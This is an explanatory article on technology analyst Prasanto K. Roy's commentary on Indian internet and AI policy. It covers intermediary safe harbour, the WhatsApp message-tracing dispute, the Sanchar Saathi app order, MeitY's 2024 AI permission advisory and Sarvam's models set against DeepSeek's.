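# Prasanto K. Roy's commentary on AI regulation and technology policy in India

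## Who Prasanto K. Roy is and the Indian rules he comments on

Prasanto K. Roy is a technology writer and analyst in Delhi who has commented on India's internet and artificial intelligence (AI) policy for the BBC and other outlets. His comments relate to three episodes: a plan to make WhatsApp trace messages to their first sender, the government's handling of AI models, and a set of 2026 rules on deepfakes and the fast removal of online content. In all three, the government acted through the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which writes most of India's internet and AI rules. Much of the dispute is about the legal conditions under which an online service avoids liability for what its users post.

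### Career

According to Consultancy.in's *FTI Consulting promotes Prasanto Roy to Managing Director* (2022), Roy worked as a technology editor for two decades and was president and chief editor at CyberMedia, a large Indian publisher of technology titles, for more than ten years. He ran a group of ten CyberMedia titles on information technology and telecoms, including the web portal CIOL.com, according to a speaker's biography in NPC 2011's conference programme, *Power panel what should the Indian entrepreneur be doing different*.

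After CyberMedia, Roy was a vice president at the National Association of Software and Services Companies (NASSCOM), the trade association of India's IT services industry. He headed its work on the domestic market and its council for internet, mobile and e-commerce businesses, and dealt with industry and government on policy. The rules described below apply to internet and e-commerce firms, among others, so in this role Roy worked on behalf of regulated businesses.

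In August 2018 he joined FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, as a senior director in its strategic communications division in Delhi, to advise technology, media and telecoms clients (FTI Consulting, 2018). The division has about 800 consultants worldwide and, according to FTI Consulting's *About us*, serves boards and senior executives. In March 2022 the firm promoted him to managing director, a rank that Consultancy.in equates with partner, and described his field as "executive communications, public advocacy and corporate reputation counsel" (FTI Consulting, 2022). Companies pay for his help with policy and their public standing.

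Roy kept writing for the press during these years. He has written for the BBC, India Today, Al Jazeera and Hindustan Times, and has appeared as a technology expert on the BBC and the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The BBC did not tell its readers about his advisory work. Its byline for his 2019 article *Why India wants to track WhatsApp messages* described him only as "a technology writer", although he had been at FTI for more than a year.

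Neither of FTI's two announcements names Roy's clients, so they can't be used to tie a particular opinion to a particular company. His objections to government policy also overlap with those of digital rights groups, which are concerned with users' freedom of speech rather than the cost to platforms. Still, he has spent much of his later career among companies that gain from lighter rules, so the reasons he offers deserve more weight than his standing as an independent observer.

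### The published record

The record of Roy's views consists of his signed columns and short quotations in other reporters' stories. His BBC column on WhatsApp is his fullest statement on internet regulation. The record on AI is much smaller, and part of it comes from quotations in the press.

Abhishek Dey's *India orders social media firms to remove unlawful content within three hours*, a BBC report from February 2026, is typical of the second kind. Roy appears in three short paragraphs near the end as a "Delhi-based technology analyst". Dey quotes only two fragments of what Roy said and paraphrases the rest.

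A quotation in a news report supports less than a column does, because the reporter chooses the question and quotes only part of the answer. The rest may have included evidence, exceptions or doubts. In Dey's report, Roy calls India's new regime "perhaps the most extreme takedown regime in any democracy". This is good evidence that he held the view, at least tentatively, but not that the view is correct, because the report does not give the countries he had in mind or the deadlines he was comparing. Readers could also confuse the speakers, since the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, and Anushka Jain, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab, both warn in the same story that short deadlines will push platforms towards automated removal. Roy makes a similar point, but their wording and arguments are not his.

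A column lets the reader follow Roy's reasoning from start to finish, but it can mix his views with other people's. In the WhatsApp piece, he reports privacy activists' fear that the government would use tracing against its critics, and adds in his own voice that this is "no unfounded worry". The technical objections to tracing come from a WhatsApp executive, whom Roy quotes without vouching for the claims. A column also reflects his view when he wrote it, so his 2019 comments on draft rules are not comments on the law of 2026.

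### Intermediaries and safe harbour

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) is the basis of India's internet rules. Parliament adopted it in June 2000, and it came into force that October. The companies Roy comments on fall under it as *intermediaries*. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) defines an intermediary as any person or company that receives, stores or transmits electronic records for others. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* lists telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as examples. Roy calls the definition "sweeping" and points out that it includes Wikipedia.

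Intermediaries have conditional protection from liability, known as *safe harbour*. Roy compares them to a phone company, which is not legally liable for what its customers discuss over its lines. He dates the protection to 2011, but according to PRS Legislative Research, Parliament added the exemption to the IT Act in a 2008 amendment, and the government followed in 2011 with rules on what intermediaries had to do in return. The 2011 date therefore fits the detailed conditions better than the protection itself.

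The protection is in section 79 of the Act. Its first subsection states the general principle that an intermediary is not liable for third-party information it hosts or makes available. The text is reproduced in *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), from UNODC's United Nations legal database.

The second subsection sets conditions. The service must either do no more than provide access to a system that carries or temporarily stores other people's information, or it must not start the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) explains that the service must also exercise due diligence and comply with government rules.

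Under the third subsection, an intermediary loses the protection if it abets, aids or induces the unlawful act. It also loses the protection if it fails to act quickly once it has "actual knowledge", or once the government or a government agency has notified it, that someone is using material under its control to break the law.

Suppose that a video site hosts a clip in which a faked banker recommends a fraudulent investment. Viewers lose money. As long as the site meets the conditions and knows nothing of the clip, they can pursue the person who posted it, but section 79 stands in the way of a claim against the site. An authorised agency then sends the site a valid takedown order, and the site ignores it. The site can no longer rely on section 79 for that clip, and victims or prosecutors can proceed against it as well. They still have to win. A court must find that the site broke some other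 law, such as the law on fraud, because losing safe harbour is not an offence and carries no fine of its own. (If the order had come from a court, defying it could also be contempt.)

The government also has a second, harsher power. Under section 69A, it can order an intermediary to block information on listed grounds, which include the security of the state, public order and friendly relations with foreign states. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) contrasts this power with the section 79 notice. A section 69A order needs written reasons. Except in emergencies, a committee first examines the request, and the person or company hosting the material has 48 hours to respond. An intermediary that disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

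Pranesh Prakash, a writer on Indian internet law, argues in *Internet blocking and shutdowns in India and international human rights law* (2024) that section 79 gives the government no power to block anything and only states when an exemption stops applying. On one reading he sets out, section 79 only backs up section 69A, so a service that ignores a blocking order loses its exemption for that specific content. The government has read section 79 more broadly and used it as a basis for separate duties to remove content.

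MeitY does not necessarily send the notices. In October 2026, a senior ministry official said that it was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). Other authorities can send notices. In May 2026, for instance, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) published a Gazette notification on its own notices to intermediaries under section 79.

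The conditions in section 79 suit a phone line better than a social network that decides what each user sees. A senior official told Business Standard in November 2026 that a platform whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress posts is no longer "just a pipeline", and that the government was considering withdrawing their blanket protection. The talks were at an early stage. AI services raise the same difficulty, since a chatbot composes its answers. Whether an AI service counts as an intermediary is left to be argued case by case. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, as the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

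### How the IT Rules attach duties to safe harbour

Section 79 requires due diligence, which the government defines in rules. The current set is the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (IT Rules), which the government issued on 25 February 2021 and has amended repeatedly. Rule 3, "Due diligence by an intermediary", applies to social media and online gaming companies, among others, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026).

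MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), a written answer to a member of Parliament, goes through the main duties:

- Platforms must bar eleven types of content in their terms of use, including misinformation and the impersonation of another person.
- They must remove prohibited content within a set time after a court order, a government notice or a complaint from the person impersonated. The limit was 36 hours for official orders until the February 2026 amendments cut it to three.
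- Large social media companies must make it possible to identify the first sender of a message in certain serious cases. This is the traceability duty that grew out of the plan Roy wrote about in 2019.

MeitY told Parliament that a platform that fails in these duties loses its safe harbour and can face action or prosecution under any law in force, including the penal code. The ministry can add due diligence duties without another vote in Parliament, and a company has to accept them to keep its protection.

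MeitY's position that the loss of protection is automatic and general is disputed, and the courts may not accept all of it. Prakash notes that the Supreme Court struck down the part of the 2011 rules that let private individuals demand removals, but did not clarify what happens when an intermediary fails to implement the rules in general. He also objects that the 2021 rules include powers, not explicitly granted by section 79, to block online news and streaming content.

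### Acts, rules and advisories

An *act* is a law that Parliament has passed, and only Parliament can change it. Withdrawing safe harbour from social networks would therefore require amending the IT Act, which officials expect to take time.

A *rule* is law that the government makes under a power an act gives it. For example, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology cited sections 79 and 87 of the IT Act as its authority for *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (2011). A rule binds companies as an act does, provided it stays within the power Parliament granted, and a court can strike it down if it does not.

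An *advisory* is a notice in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. The *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*, from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and investors, describes such instruments as carrying "no independent legal authority". MeitY has nevertheless written advisories as if they had considerable legal authority. In an advisory dated 26 December 2023, it warned intermediaries that they would automatically lose their exemption under section 79 if they failed to follow the prescribed due diligence.

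The warning is sound when an advisory repeats a duty already in the rules, because platforms must follow the rule anyway. It is weaker when the ministry asks for more than the rules require. The December 2023 advisory, for example, called for reminding users about prohibited content at every login. Rule 3, even after MeitY tightened it in February 2026, requires platforms to inform users only once every three months. The same uncertainty applied to the ministry's March 2024 advisory on AI models.

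MeitY has since proposed that platforms must comply with its "clarifications, advisories and directions" to keep safe harbour. It published the draft amendments on 30 March 2026 with a covering notice, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026). ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reported that no rule had previously tied safe harbour to obeying such directions, and that platforms could contest them or delay acting on them without consequence. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) criticised the change because the duty to comply would no longer depend on a court order or a formal government notification. In August an official said that the ministry might bring this part of the draft into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

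The form of a ministry's request can therefore matter as much as its content. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that MeitY had issued an advisory asking platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users, which gives them more information about why a post was removed. Under the draft rule, a platform that ignored even this request would risk its safe harbour.

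## The plan to trace WhatsApp messages, and privacy law

In his 2019 BBC column, Roy examined draft rules that would require messaging services to monitor messages and identify whoever first sent them. The government issued a revised version in 2021, and WhatsApp challenged it in court. Several of Roy's predictions can now be checked, but the court has not yet decided whether the government can require tracing.

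### The killings and the government's demands

The proposal followed a series of mob attacks on innocent strangers. The most frequent trigger was false messages about child kidnappers, which could reach tens of thousands of people within hours. Roy reports more than 50 documented cases of mob violence over two years, and more than 40 deaths in 2017 and 2018. The BBC added the death toll a day after publication. One victim was a man officials had hired to tour villages with a loudspeaker and tell people not to believe the rumours.

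Facebook, YouTube and the Indian app ShareChat also carried such material, but WhatsApp got most of the attention because it was by far the most popular, with 400 million of its 1.5 billion users in India. After the government asked it to help in 2018, WhatsApp limited users to five forwards at a time and labelled the messages "forwarded". According to a WhatsApp spokesperson cited by Roy, these steps cut forwarding by 25%, and the company was also banning two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. The 25% covers forwards of every kind, including jokes and festival greetings, so we can't tell from it whether dangerous rumours spread less or whether fewer people died.

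The government also wanted WhatsApp to monitor messages with automated tools so that it could take specific ones down, and to report the original sender of a message or video. Roy also reports the government's side. The attorney general had told the Supreme Court that social media companies had "no business to enter the country" if they could not decrypt information for investigators. An official complained to Roy, off the record, that the companies had even gone to court to stop the government, and said that surveillance in China went much further. Roy agrees about China, where messages containing banned words disappear from the WeChat app.

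Roy shares the activists' fear that the government would trace its critics. He cites people who had faced sedition charges after criticising the government's crackdown in Kashmir or signing a letter of protest to the prime minister. These cases involved the use of an existing law rather than tracing, but they are relevant because the attorney general had named sedition as one of the crimes for which investigators needed decrypted messages. The government's legal case for tracing was already broader than its public case, which was about lynchings.

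The India policy head of a global technology company was calmer, telling Roy that bureaucrats, politicians and police officers all used WhatsApp and that "no one wants to shut it down". The executive said officials wanted WhatsApp to take more serious steps. Roy notes that the executive could not say what those steps should be, and Roy doesn't propose any either.

### How a service could find the first sender

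With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Each phone has a secret key that never leaves it and a matching public key that it shares. Suppose Asha writes to Bilal. Her phone combines her secret key with his public key to compute a value that only their two phones can work out, and uses it to scramble the message. WhatsApp's servers pass on the scrambled text, so the company can tell that Asha's account sent something to Bilal's, and when, but can't read it.

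If Bilal forwards the message to Chitra, his phone unscrambles it and scrambles it again with a different key. The two scrambled versions look unrelated, so the servers can't tell that they contain the same words, and WhatsApp can't simply trace a rumour back through its records. The forwarding limit and the label didn't have this problem, because the app on the user's phone can apply both.

WhatsApp does hold a lot of other data. The India Forum's *WhatsApp in India* (2022) lists the sender, the recipient, their locations and devices, and the length and type of each message. Investigators can use these records to see who is in contact with whom, but not to link a particular rumour to the person who started it.

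One way around this is to store *message fingerprints*. Before encrypting a message, the phone would run it through a hash function, which turns any text or file into a short string of characters. The same message always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly recover the message from the string. The phone would send this fingerprint to WhatsApp, which would store it with the sender's number and the time. If the police later got a copy of a rumour from a recipient, WhatsApp could compute its fingerprint and look for the earliest match.

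Another way is to attach the first sender's identity to the message, encrypted so that only the company or an authorised agency can read it. The identity would stay attached whenever the message was forwarded.

Both designs leave the message text encrypted in transit, so a supporter can say that they do not break encryption. But a fingerprint hides a message only from people who cannot guess what it says. An official who wanted to know who had shared a certain slogan or a link to a news article could compute its fingerprint and search the database for it. End-to-end encryption is meant to prevent this kind of search.

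Both designs would require WhatsApp to keep records or labels for every message. The government has said that it expects WhatsApp to trace only messages that spread misinformation, and only on an order from a competent authority, but WhatsApp cannot know in advance which message an order will concern. According to The India Forum, the company's main argument in court is that if it can trace some messages, it can trace any message. In the remarks that Roy quotes, Carl Woog, WhatsApp's head of communications, had earlier asked people to imagine WhatsApp keeping a record of their phone number with every message, and said that the result would not be "fundamentally private". In a 2022 article listed in Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on India*, Divyank Katira and Gurshabad Grover of the Centre for Internet and Society warn that the tracing rule exposes half a billion people's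 private communications to new forms of abuse.

Tracing is also easy to evade. Changing one character of a message or re-saving an image at a different quality produces a new fingerprint. Under the labelling design, a person who copies the text into a new message instead of forwarding it would become its first sender. Someone with a modified app might be able to attach another person's identity to a message unless the label also carried a digital signature.

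Even a system that worked perfectly might find the wrong person. The India Forum gives the example of a user who copies an inflammatory post from Twitter into WhatsApp, where it goes viral. Tracing would lead the police to this user, not to the post's author. The same could happen with a message copied from an email or a pamphlet. Tracing also comes too late to stop a rumour that reaches thousands of people in an afternoon. At most, it could help the police prosecute someone afterwards and deter others.

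### Roy's predictions and the 2021 rules

Roy expected the final rules by January 2020, but they came more than a year later. Rule 4(2) imposes the tracing duty on large social media companies that mainly provide messaging. A court or a government authority can order a trace, according to the financial news site Money9. The authority would act under section 69 of the IT Act, which deals with interception and decryption, so officials do not need a judge's approval. The rule limits tracing to serious offences, but these include offences against public order, a category that could cover a lynching rumour and, on a broad reading, a call to protest. This limit therefore does not remove the danger that concerned Roy and the activists.

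WhatsApp filed its challenge in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, according to Bhatt and Joshi Associates' *WhatsApp Challenges IT Rules 2021 on Traceability Clause*. It asked the court to declare that the rule is unconstitutional and goes beyond the IT Act, and to rule out criminal liability for not complying, according to Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp*. At a hearing in April 2024, the company's lawyer said that if it were told to break encryption, "then WhatsApp goes". When the judges asked whether any other country had considered the issue, the lawyer replied that no other country had such a rule, "not even in Brazil", according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The court adjourned the case until that August. It was still pending two years later, according to Naregal's *Can India Force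 WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (2026).

The long delay fits what the policy executive told Roy. The government has not dropped its demand, and WhatsApp has kept operating in India without a ruling on whether it must comply. The delay also leaves Roy's main argument untested. He wrote that compliance would weaken apps worldwide, because companies find it difficult to maintain different versions for different countries.

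WhatsApp does treat countries differently when the law requires it, which is some evidence against this. According to The India Forum, its 2021 privacy policy allowed it to share Indian users' data with other Facebook companies, while European users could opt out. But separate data-sharing terms are much easier to run than separate encryption, because a chat between someone in Delhi and someone in London is only as private as the less private of their two apps. Roy's argument is therefore plausible for any company that chooses to comply. The lawyer's remark in 2024 suggests that WhatsApp might instead leave India and change nothing elsewhere, though companies have reason to make such threats in court and may not carry them out.

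Roy warned that the draft defined an intermediary so broadly that Wikipedia might have to shut out Indian readers if the draft became law, but Wikipedia was still available in India in 2025. The definition is still broad, but in the final text the government limited the tracing duty to large messaging services, which do not include Wikipedia.

He also thought the government would probably tell internet providers to block messaging services that refused to comply, and named Signal and Telegram as services that might be blocked. The US news site Daily Dot lists Signal among the services that the tracing rule covers. Signal was also still available in India in 2025.

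Telegram did go offline for six days in June 2026, but for another reason. The government blocked it after leaks from NEET, the national entrance exam for medical colleges. Narayan (2026), in *No Safe Harbour*, puts the number of affected users at 150 million. The government used its section 69A blocking power, which covers "information". On 19 June the Delhi High Court dismissed Telegram's challenge. The court reasoned that the Act's definition of information includes software and code, that a platform is made of both, and that the government can therefore block the whole platform.

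Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Narayan finds the reading strained because a platform is a place where people store and exchange information, and he thinks Parliament would have granted such a large power explicitly. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, considers the reading defensible on the text but objects that the court set no limit on when the government may use the power. Roy was right that the government would be willing to cut off a major messaging service, but the dispute was over exam leaks, not tracing, so it does not confirm his prediction about the cause. The government now has a precedent for blocking an entire app, but to block one for refusing to trace messages, it would still have to justify the order on one of the grounds in section 69A.

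### Data protection law

While the government was defending tracing, it argued in a separate case over WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy that the informational privacy of Indians was "sacrosanct", according to The India Forum. WhatsApp told the court that it would not force Indian users to accept the policy until India had a data protection law in effect.

Parliament passed that law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in 2023. The government issued the detailed rules on 13 November 2025, according to The Leaflet's *India's new Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. Companies may collect only the personal data they need for a specific purpose, and must tell users when a breach affects them (Krishnan, 2025, *India's new data law sparks surveillance fears*). The main duties take effect on 13 May 2027, according to the law firm JSA (2025).

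Roy is not known to have commented publicly on the Act as passed or on the 2025 rules. *Recommendations to the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* (2023), a submission on an earlier draft by FTI Consulting and Law Offices of Panag and Babu, lists him as one of three contacts. The two firms signed the covering letter and drew partly on a roundtable with business leaders and policy specialists. The submission is good evidence of the work Roy was involved in at FTI, but not of his personal opinions.

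Several of the firms' requests would have reduced the burden on companies. The firms wanted the government to set a high threshold for "significant data fiduciaries", the large data users with extra duties, and to let companies process data to fulfil a contract. They also asked it to reduce the risk of penalties after a breach for companies that had taken reasonable security measures, and proposed letting teenagers aged 13 to 17 consent for themselves.

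Other requests would have restrained the government. The firms objected to its "unchecked power" to exempt organisations from the law, and wanted published criteria for exemptions. They also wanted outside experts and judges to help set up the Data Protection Board, so that it would be independent. The government appoints the Board, which has four members. The firms had more success in asking for a clear timetable so that companies could prepare, which the 2025 rules provide.

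### The Sanchar Saathi order

Roy did comment publicly on another privacy dispute that winter. On 28 November 2025 the Department of Telecommunications, which is separate from MeitY, ordered manufacturers and importers to install a government app called Sanchar Saathi on new phones sold in India. The Ministry of Communications (2025) made the order public on 1 December in *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App*. Companies had 90 days to comply, and the app had to be working when users first set up the phone, with none of its functions disabled.

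People can use the app to check a phone's IMEI, the 15-digit number that identifies the device, and to report theft or suspected fraud. The government said the app would protect buyers from stolen and counterfeit phones. According to official figures, it had helped recover more than 700,000 lost phones.

Roy told the BBC that the bigger concern was how much access the app might eventually have. "We can't see exactly what it's doing," he said, but it was asking for "potential access to just about everything from flashlight to camera" (reprinted in The Morning's *India tells smartphone makers to put state-run cyber safety app*, 2025). The app's privacy policy supports him, with permissions that cover calls, messages, call logs, photos, files and the camera, according to a later version of the BBC story, The Ghana Report's *India tells smartphone makers to put state-run cyber safety app*. However,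 the app's Google Play Store page said that it did not collect or share user data. Roy spoke only of potential access, and the permissions make surveillance possible but don't prove that it happens.

He also predicted that the government would struggle to enforce the order, because most phone makers "prohibit installation of any government or third-party app" before sale. This claim is too broad, since many Android phones come with other companies' apps under deals the makers chose to sign. It fits Apple much better, but Apple's system ran on only about 4.5% of India's 735 million smartphones in mid-2025.

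His prediction held up anyway. Ellis-Petersen (2025) reported in *India revokes order to preload smartphones with state-owned security app* that Apple and Google had made clear they would not comply. The communications minister said that users could delete the app, but did not explain how this fitted with an order that barred companies from disabling its functions. The government withdrew the order on 3 December, two days after publishing it. It cited a sudden rise in voluntary downloads, according to Telangana Today's *Government withdraws order on mandatory Sanchar Saathi app installation* (2025).

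## Government permission for AI models and the push for an Indian one

The telecoms department withdrew the Sanchar Saathi order within days. MeitY had also backed down in March 2024, two weeks after telling platforms to get government permission before releasing some AI models. Roy does not appear to have commented publicly on that episode. His main known remarks on AI models come from a February 2025 BBC article about India's attempt to build its own, and they concern capability and industrial policy rather than regulation.

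### The permission requirement of March 2024

In an advisory of 1 March 2024, MeitY told platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before offering any "unreliable" AI model to users in India, as Sinha reported in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024). It also told them to label such models as fallible and warn users through a pop-up. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), the advisory came after Google's Gemini chatbot gave a journalist an answer about the prime minister, and as national elections approached. MeitY did not define "unreliable", and because every chatbot makes mistakes, the permission requirement could have covered all of them.

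Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, then wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that start-ups were exempt, according to currentday.pages.dev's *AI Models in India to Require Govt Approval*. But MeitY had addressed the advisory to all intermediaries and platforms, so start-ups had only his post as evidence that they were exempt.

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March and dropped the permission requirement. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that industry concerns were the reason, while JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) points to ambiguities in the first version. MeitY still expected platforms to label under-tested models, warn users that answers could be wrong, prevent bias and threats to elections, and mark synthetic media that could mislead people. The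 legal force of these duties was open to dispute, as it is with any advisory.

The published criticism came from others, such as Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, who called the advisory a "bad move by India".

### What Roy told the BBC

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and reportedly cost far less to develop. Soon afterwards Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced that India would build its own *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data that developers can use to build chatbots and other applications. He set a deadline of ten months. According to StratNews Global's *$1 billion for AI but will India look deeper after DeepSeek explosion*, the plan involved more than $1 billion and 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI.

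Roy was sceptical, saying in the BBC's *India seeks AI breakthrough* that China and the US already had a "four to five year head-start". He attributed this to their heavy investment in research and academia, and to the AI they had developed for military use, law enforcement and, more recently, language models.

According to the article's own figures, China received 60% of the world's AI patents between 2010 and 2022 and the US 20%, while India received less than half a percent. India's state AI programme was worth $1 billion, against $500 billion planned for Stargate, an AI infrastructure project in the US. These figures support Roy's view that India was far behind, but they don't show by how many years, so the length of the head start is his own estimate.

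He also criticised India's outsourcing companies, which employ millions of programmers but had kept to cheap service work instead of developing foundation models. "It's a huge gap which they left to the startups to fill," he said. He had once represented the industry at its trade association, NASSCOM.

Roy was unsure whether start-ups and government programmes could do the work quickly enough. According to the BBC's paraphrase, he considered the ten-month target a knee-jerk reaction to DeepSeek. He did not expect India to produce "anything like DeepSeek at least for the next few years".

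The article also includes arguments from people other than Roy. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI consultancy, blamed a shortage of long-term capital and weak university research. He wanted government, industry and academia to cooperate as they had on India's digital payments system. Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the AI start-up Krutrim, argued that India could advance faster by building on open models such as DeepSeek's. Unnamed experts said that India would eventually need its own foundation model to reduce its dependence on imports and its exposure to sanctions.

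### Indian models since the forecast

In April 2025 MeitY selected Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, to lead the development of a national language model, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*. A month later Sarvam released Sarvam-M, which has 24 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. Critics pointed to its low adoption, and Sarvam has since withdrawn the model from its developer service.

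The minister's ten months ran out at the end of November 2025. Larger models followed in early 2026. At a summit in February, the government-backed group BharatGen presented a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026).

Sarvam then released two models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar says the larger one came out in February, while LLM Stats' *Sarvam-105B* gives the date as 6 March. Sarvam says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on computing power provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission. Anyone can download them. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word and so need less computing power to run than their size suggests.

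The case that Roy was too pessimistic rests on the 105-billion-parameter model. Sarvam compared it with DeepSeek R1 0528, a May 2025 update of R1 and so a later version than the one Roy could have had in mind. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Subject | Sarvam-105B | DeepSeek R1 0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Competition mathematics | 85.8 | 79.4 |
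| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 45.0 | 57.6 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 49.5 | 3.2 |
| Tau2 | Customer service with software tools | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 11.2 | 8.5 |

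Sarvam's model scored higher on five of the nine tests. It was clearly weaker at repairing software and far stronger at searching the web, where R1 barely scored. It is also much smaller than DeepSeek's models. V3.2, from December 2025, has 685 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Sarvam's.

The way Sarvam built the model also counts against Roy's forecast. He had doubted that start-ups and government programmes could build one quickly, but Sarvam, a start-up with government support, produced it about three months after the minister's deadline. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the IndiaAI Mission gave about 20 start-ups access to GPUs at a 40% discount, and that Sarvam trained the model on these GPUs. The target may still have been a hasty reaction to DeepSeek, as Roy thought, but it was close to achievable.

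Roy's forecast looks more accurate if "anything like DeepSeek" means a company close to the front of the field. DeepSeek had moved beyond R1 by the time Sarvam caught up with it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model of April 2026 has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) calls it "almost on the frontier" in *DeepSeek V4*. An August update has 1.7 trillion, about sixteen times as many as Sarvam's largest model. Sarvam acknowledges that the newest models from other companies were trained with much larger computing clusters and budgets.

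Sarvam upgraded its 105-billion-parameter model on 22 November 2026 and placed it in the "Flash-Lite" class of light, low-cost models. Kanchwala reports that it averaged 73.9 across eight tests of conversational agents, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3), both cheaper models than their companies' best. The new version costs 25 rupees per million tokens (word fragments) of output, but Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists this as an introductory price until the end of 2026, so the price doesn't show whether Sarvam has matched DeepSeek on cost.

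The narrower reading fits Roy's words better. He was discussing a ten-month plan to match DeepSeek as people knew it in February 2025, and a roughly comparable model would count as "anything like" it. Sarvam proved him wrong on that reading in about a year. His prediction has held so far on the broader reading, but the period it covers, "the next few years", has not ended.

Sarvam matched a Chinese model from May 2025 within ten months, which suggests a much shorter gap than the four-to-five-year head start Roy estimated. But catching up is easier when the leader publishes its methods. Sarvam's larger model uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory on long texts, and Sarvam trained it with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek also introduced. Roy's estimate may therefore be more accurate for original research than for model quality.

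Demand for an Indian model grew in June 2026, when the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. According to Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Indian developers and policy analysts responded by calling for independent AI infrastructure. The BBC's unnamed experts had warned about this kind of dependence on foreign AI.

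The following month Sarvam said it was training a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and expected to release it within six months (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). That would be by January 2027, just under two years after Roy's forecast. The model is meant to compete with leading systems in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research. A model of this size would not necessarily perform as well as DeepSeek's, but if it did, Roy would be wrong on the broader reading too.

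### From voluntary guidelines to a possible AI law

Roy spoke to the BBC nine months before the government published its AI governance guidelines. He does not appear to have commented publicly on them or on the AI law that officials have since proposed. His position can't be inferred from the interview, because someone who thinks India is behind might want light rules so that local developers can catch up, or strict ones for the foreign models that Indians will keep using in the meantime.

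The government has changed course more than once. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems" (Carnegie India, 2024). The permission requirement followed about a year later.

The guidelines of November 2025 were a return to a lighter approach because they are voluntary. In *Nurturing digital adoption with light touch regulation*, Roy Chowdhury and Singh describe a system that combines such voluntary principles with the data protection law and measures such as labels for AI-generated content. A company faces no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, but it must still obey the laws that already apply to its products.

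By July 2026 officials had begun to doubt that existing laws would be enough. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said those laws had dealt with the first problems AI caused, but India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

Vaishnaw went further on 8 October and promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He said safety would be its most important subject and also mentioned deepfakes and skills training, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He thought legislation alone would not be enough and called for a "techno-legal solution", with industry mainly responsible for managing the risks. On 23 October he said those risks now warranted a law. Only months earlier, the government had said it did not yet need one covering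 all sectors, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

People outside the government were already debating what a law should contain. Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that India should borrow the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses, and should hold the state to the same standard as business.

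The consultation paper had still not been published on 6 December, about a month after the minister's deadline. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Until the paper appears, it is unclear whether the government wants to bring back any form of prior permission. If Parliament made such a requirement law, companies could not dismiss it as they could the March 2024 advisory.

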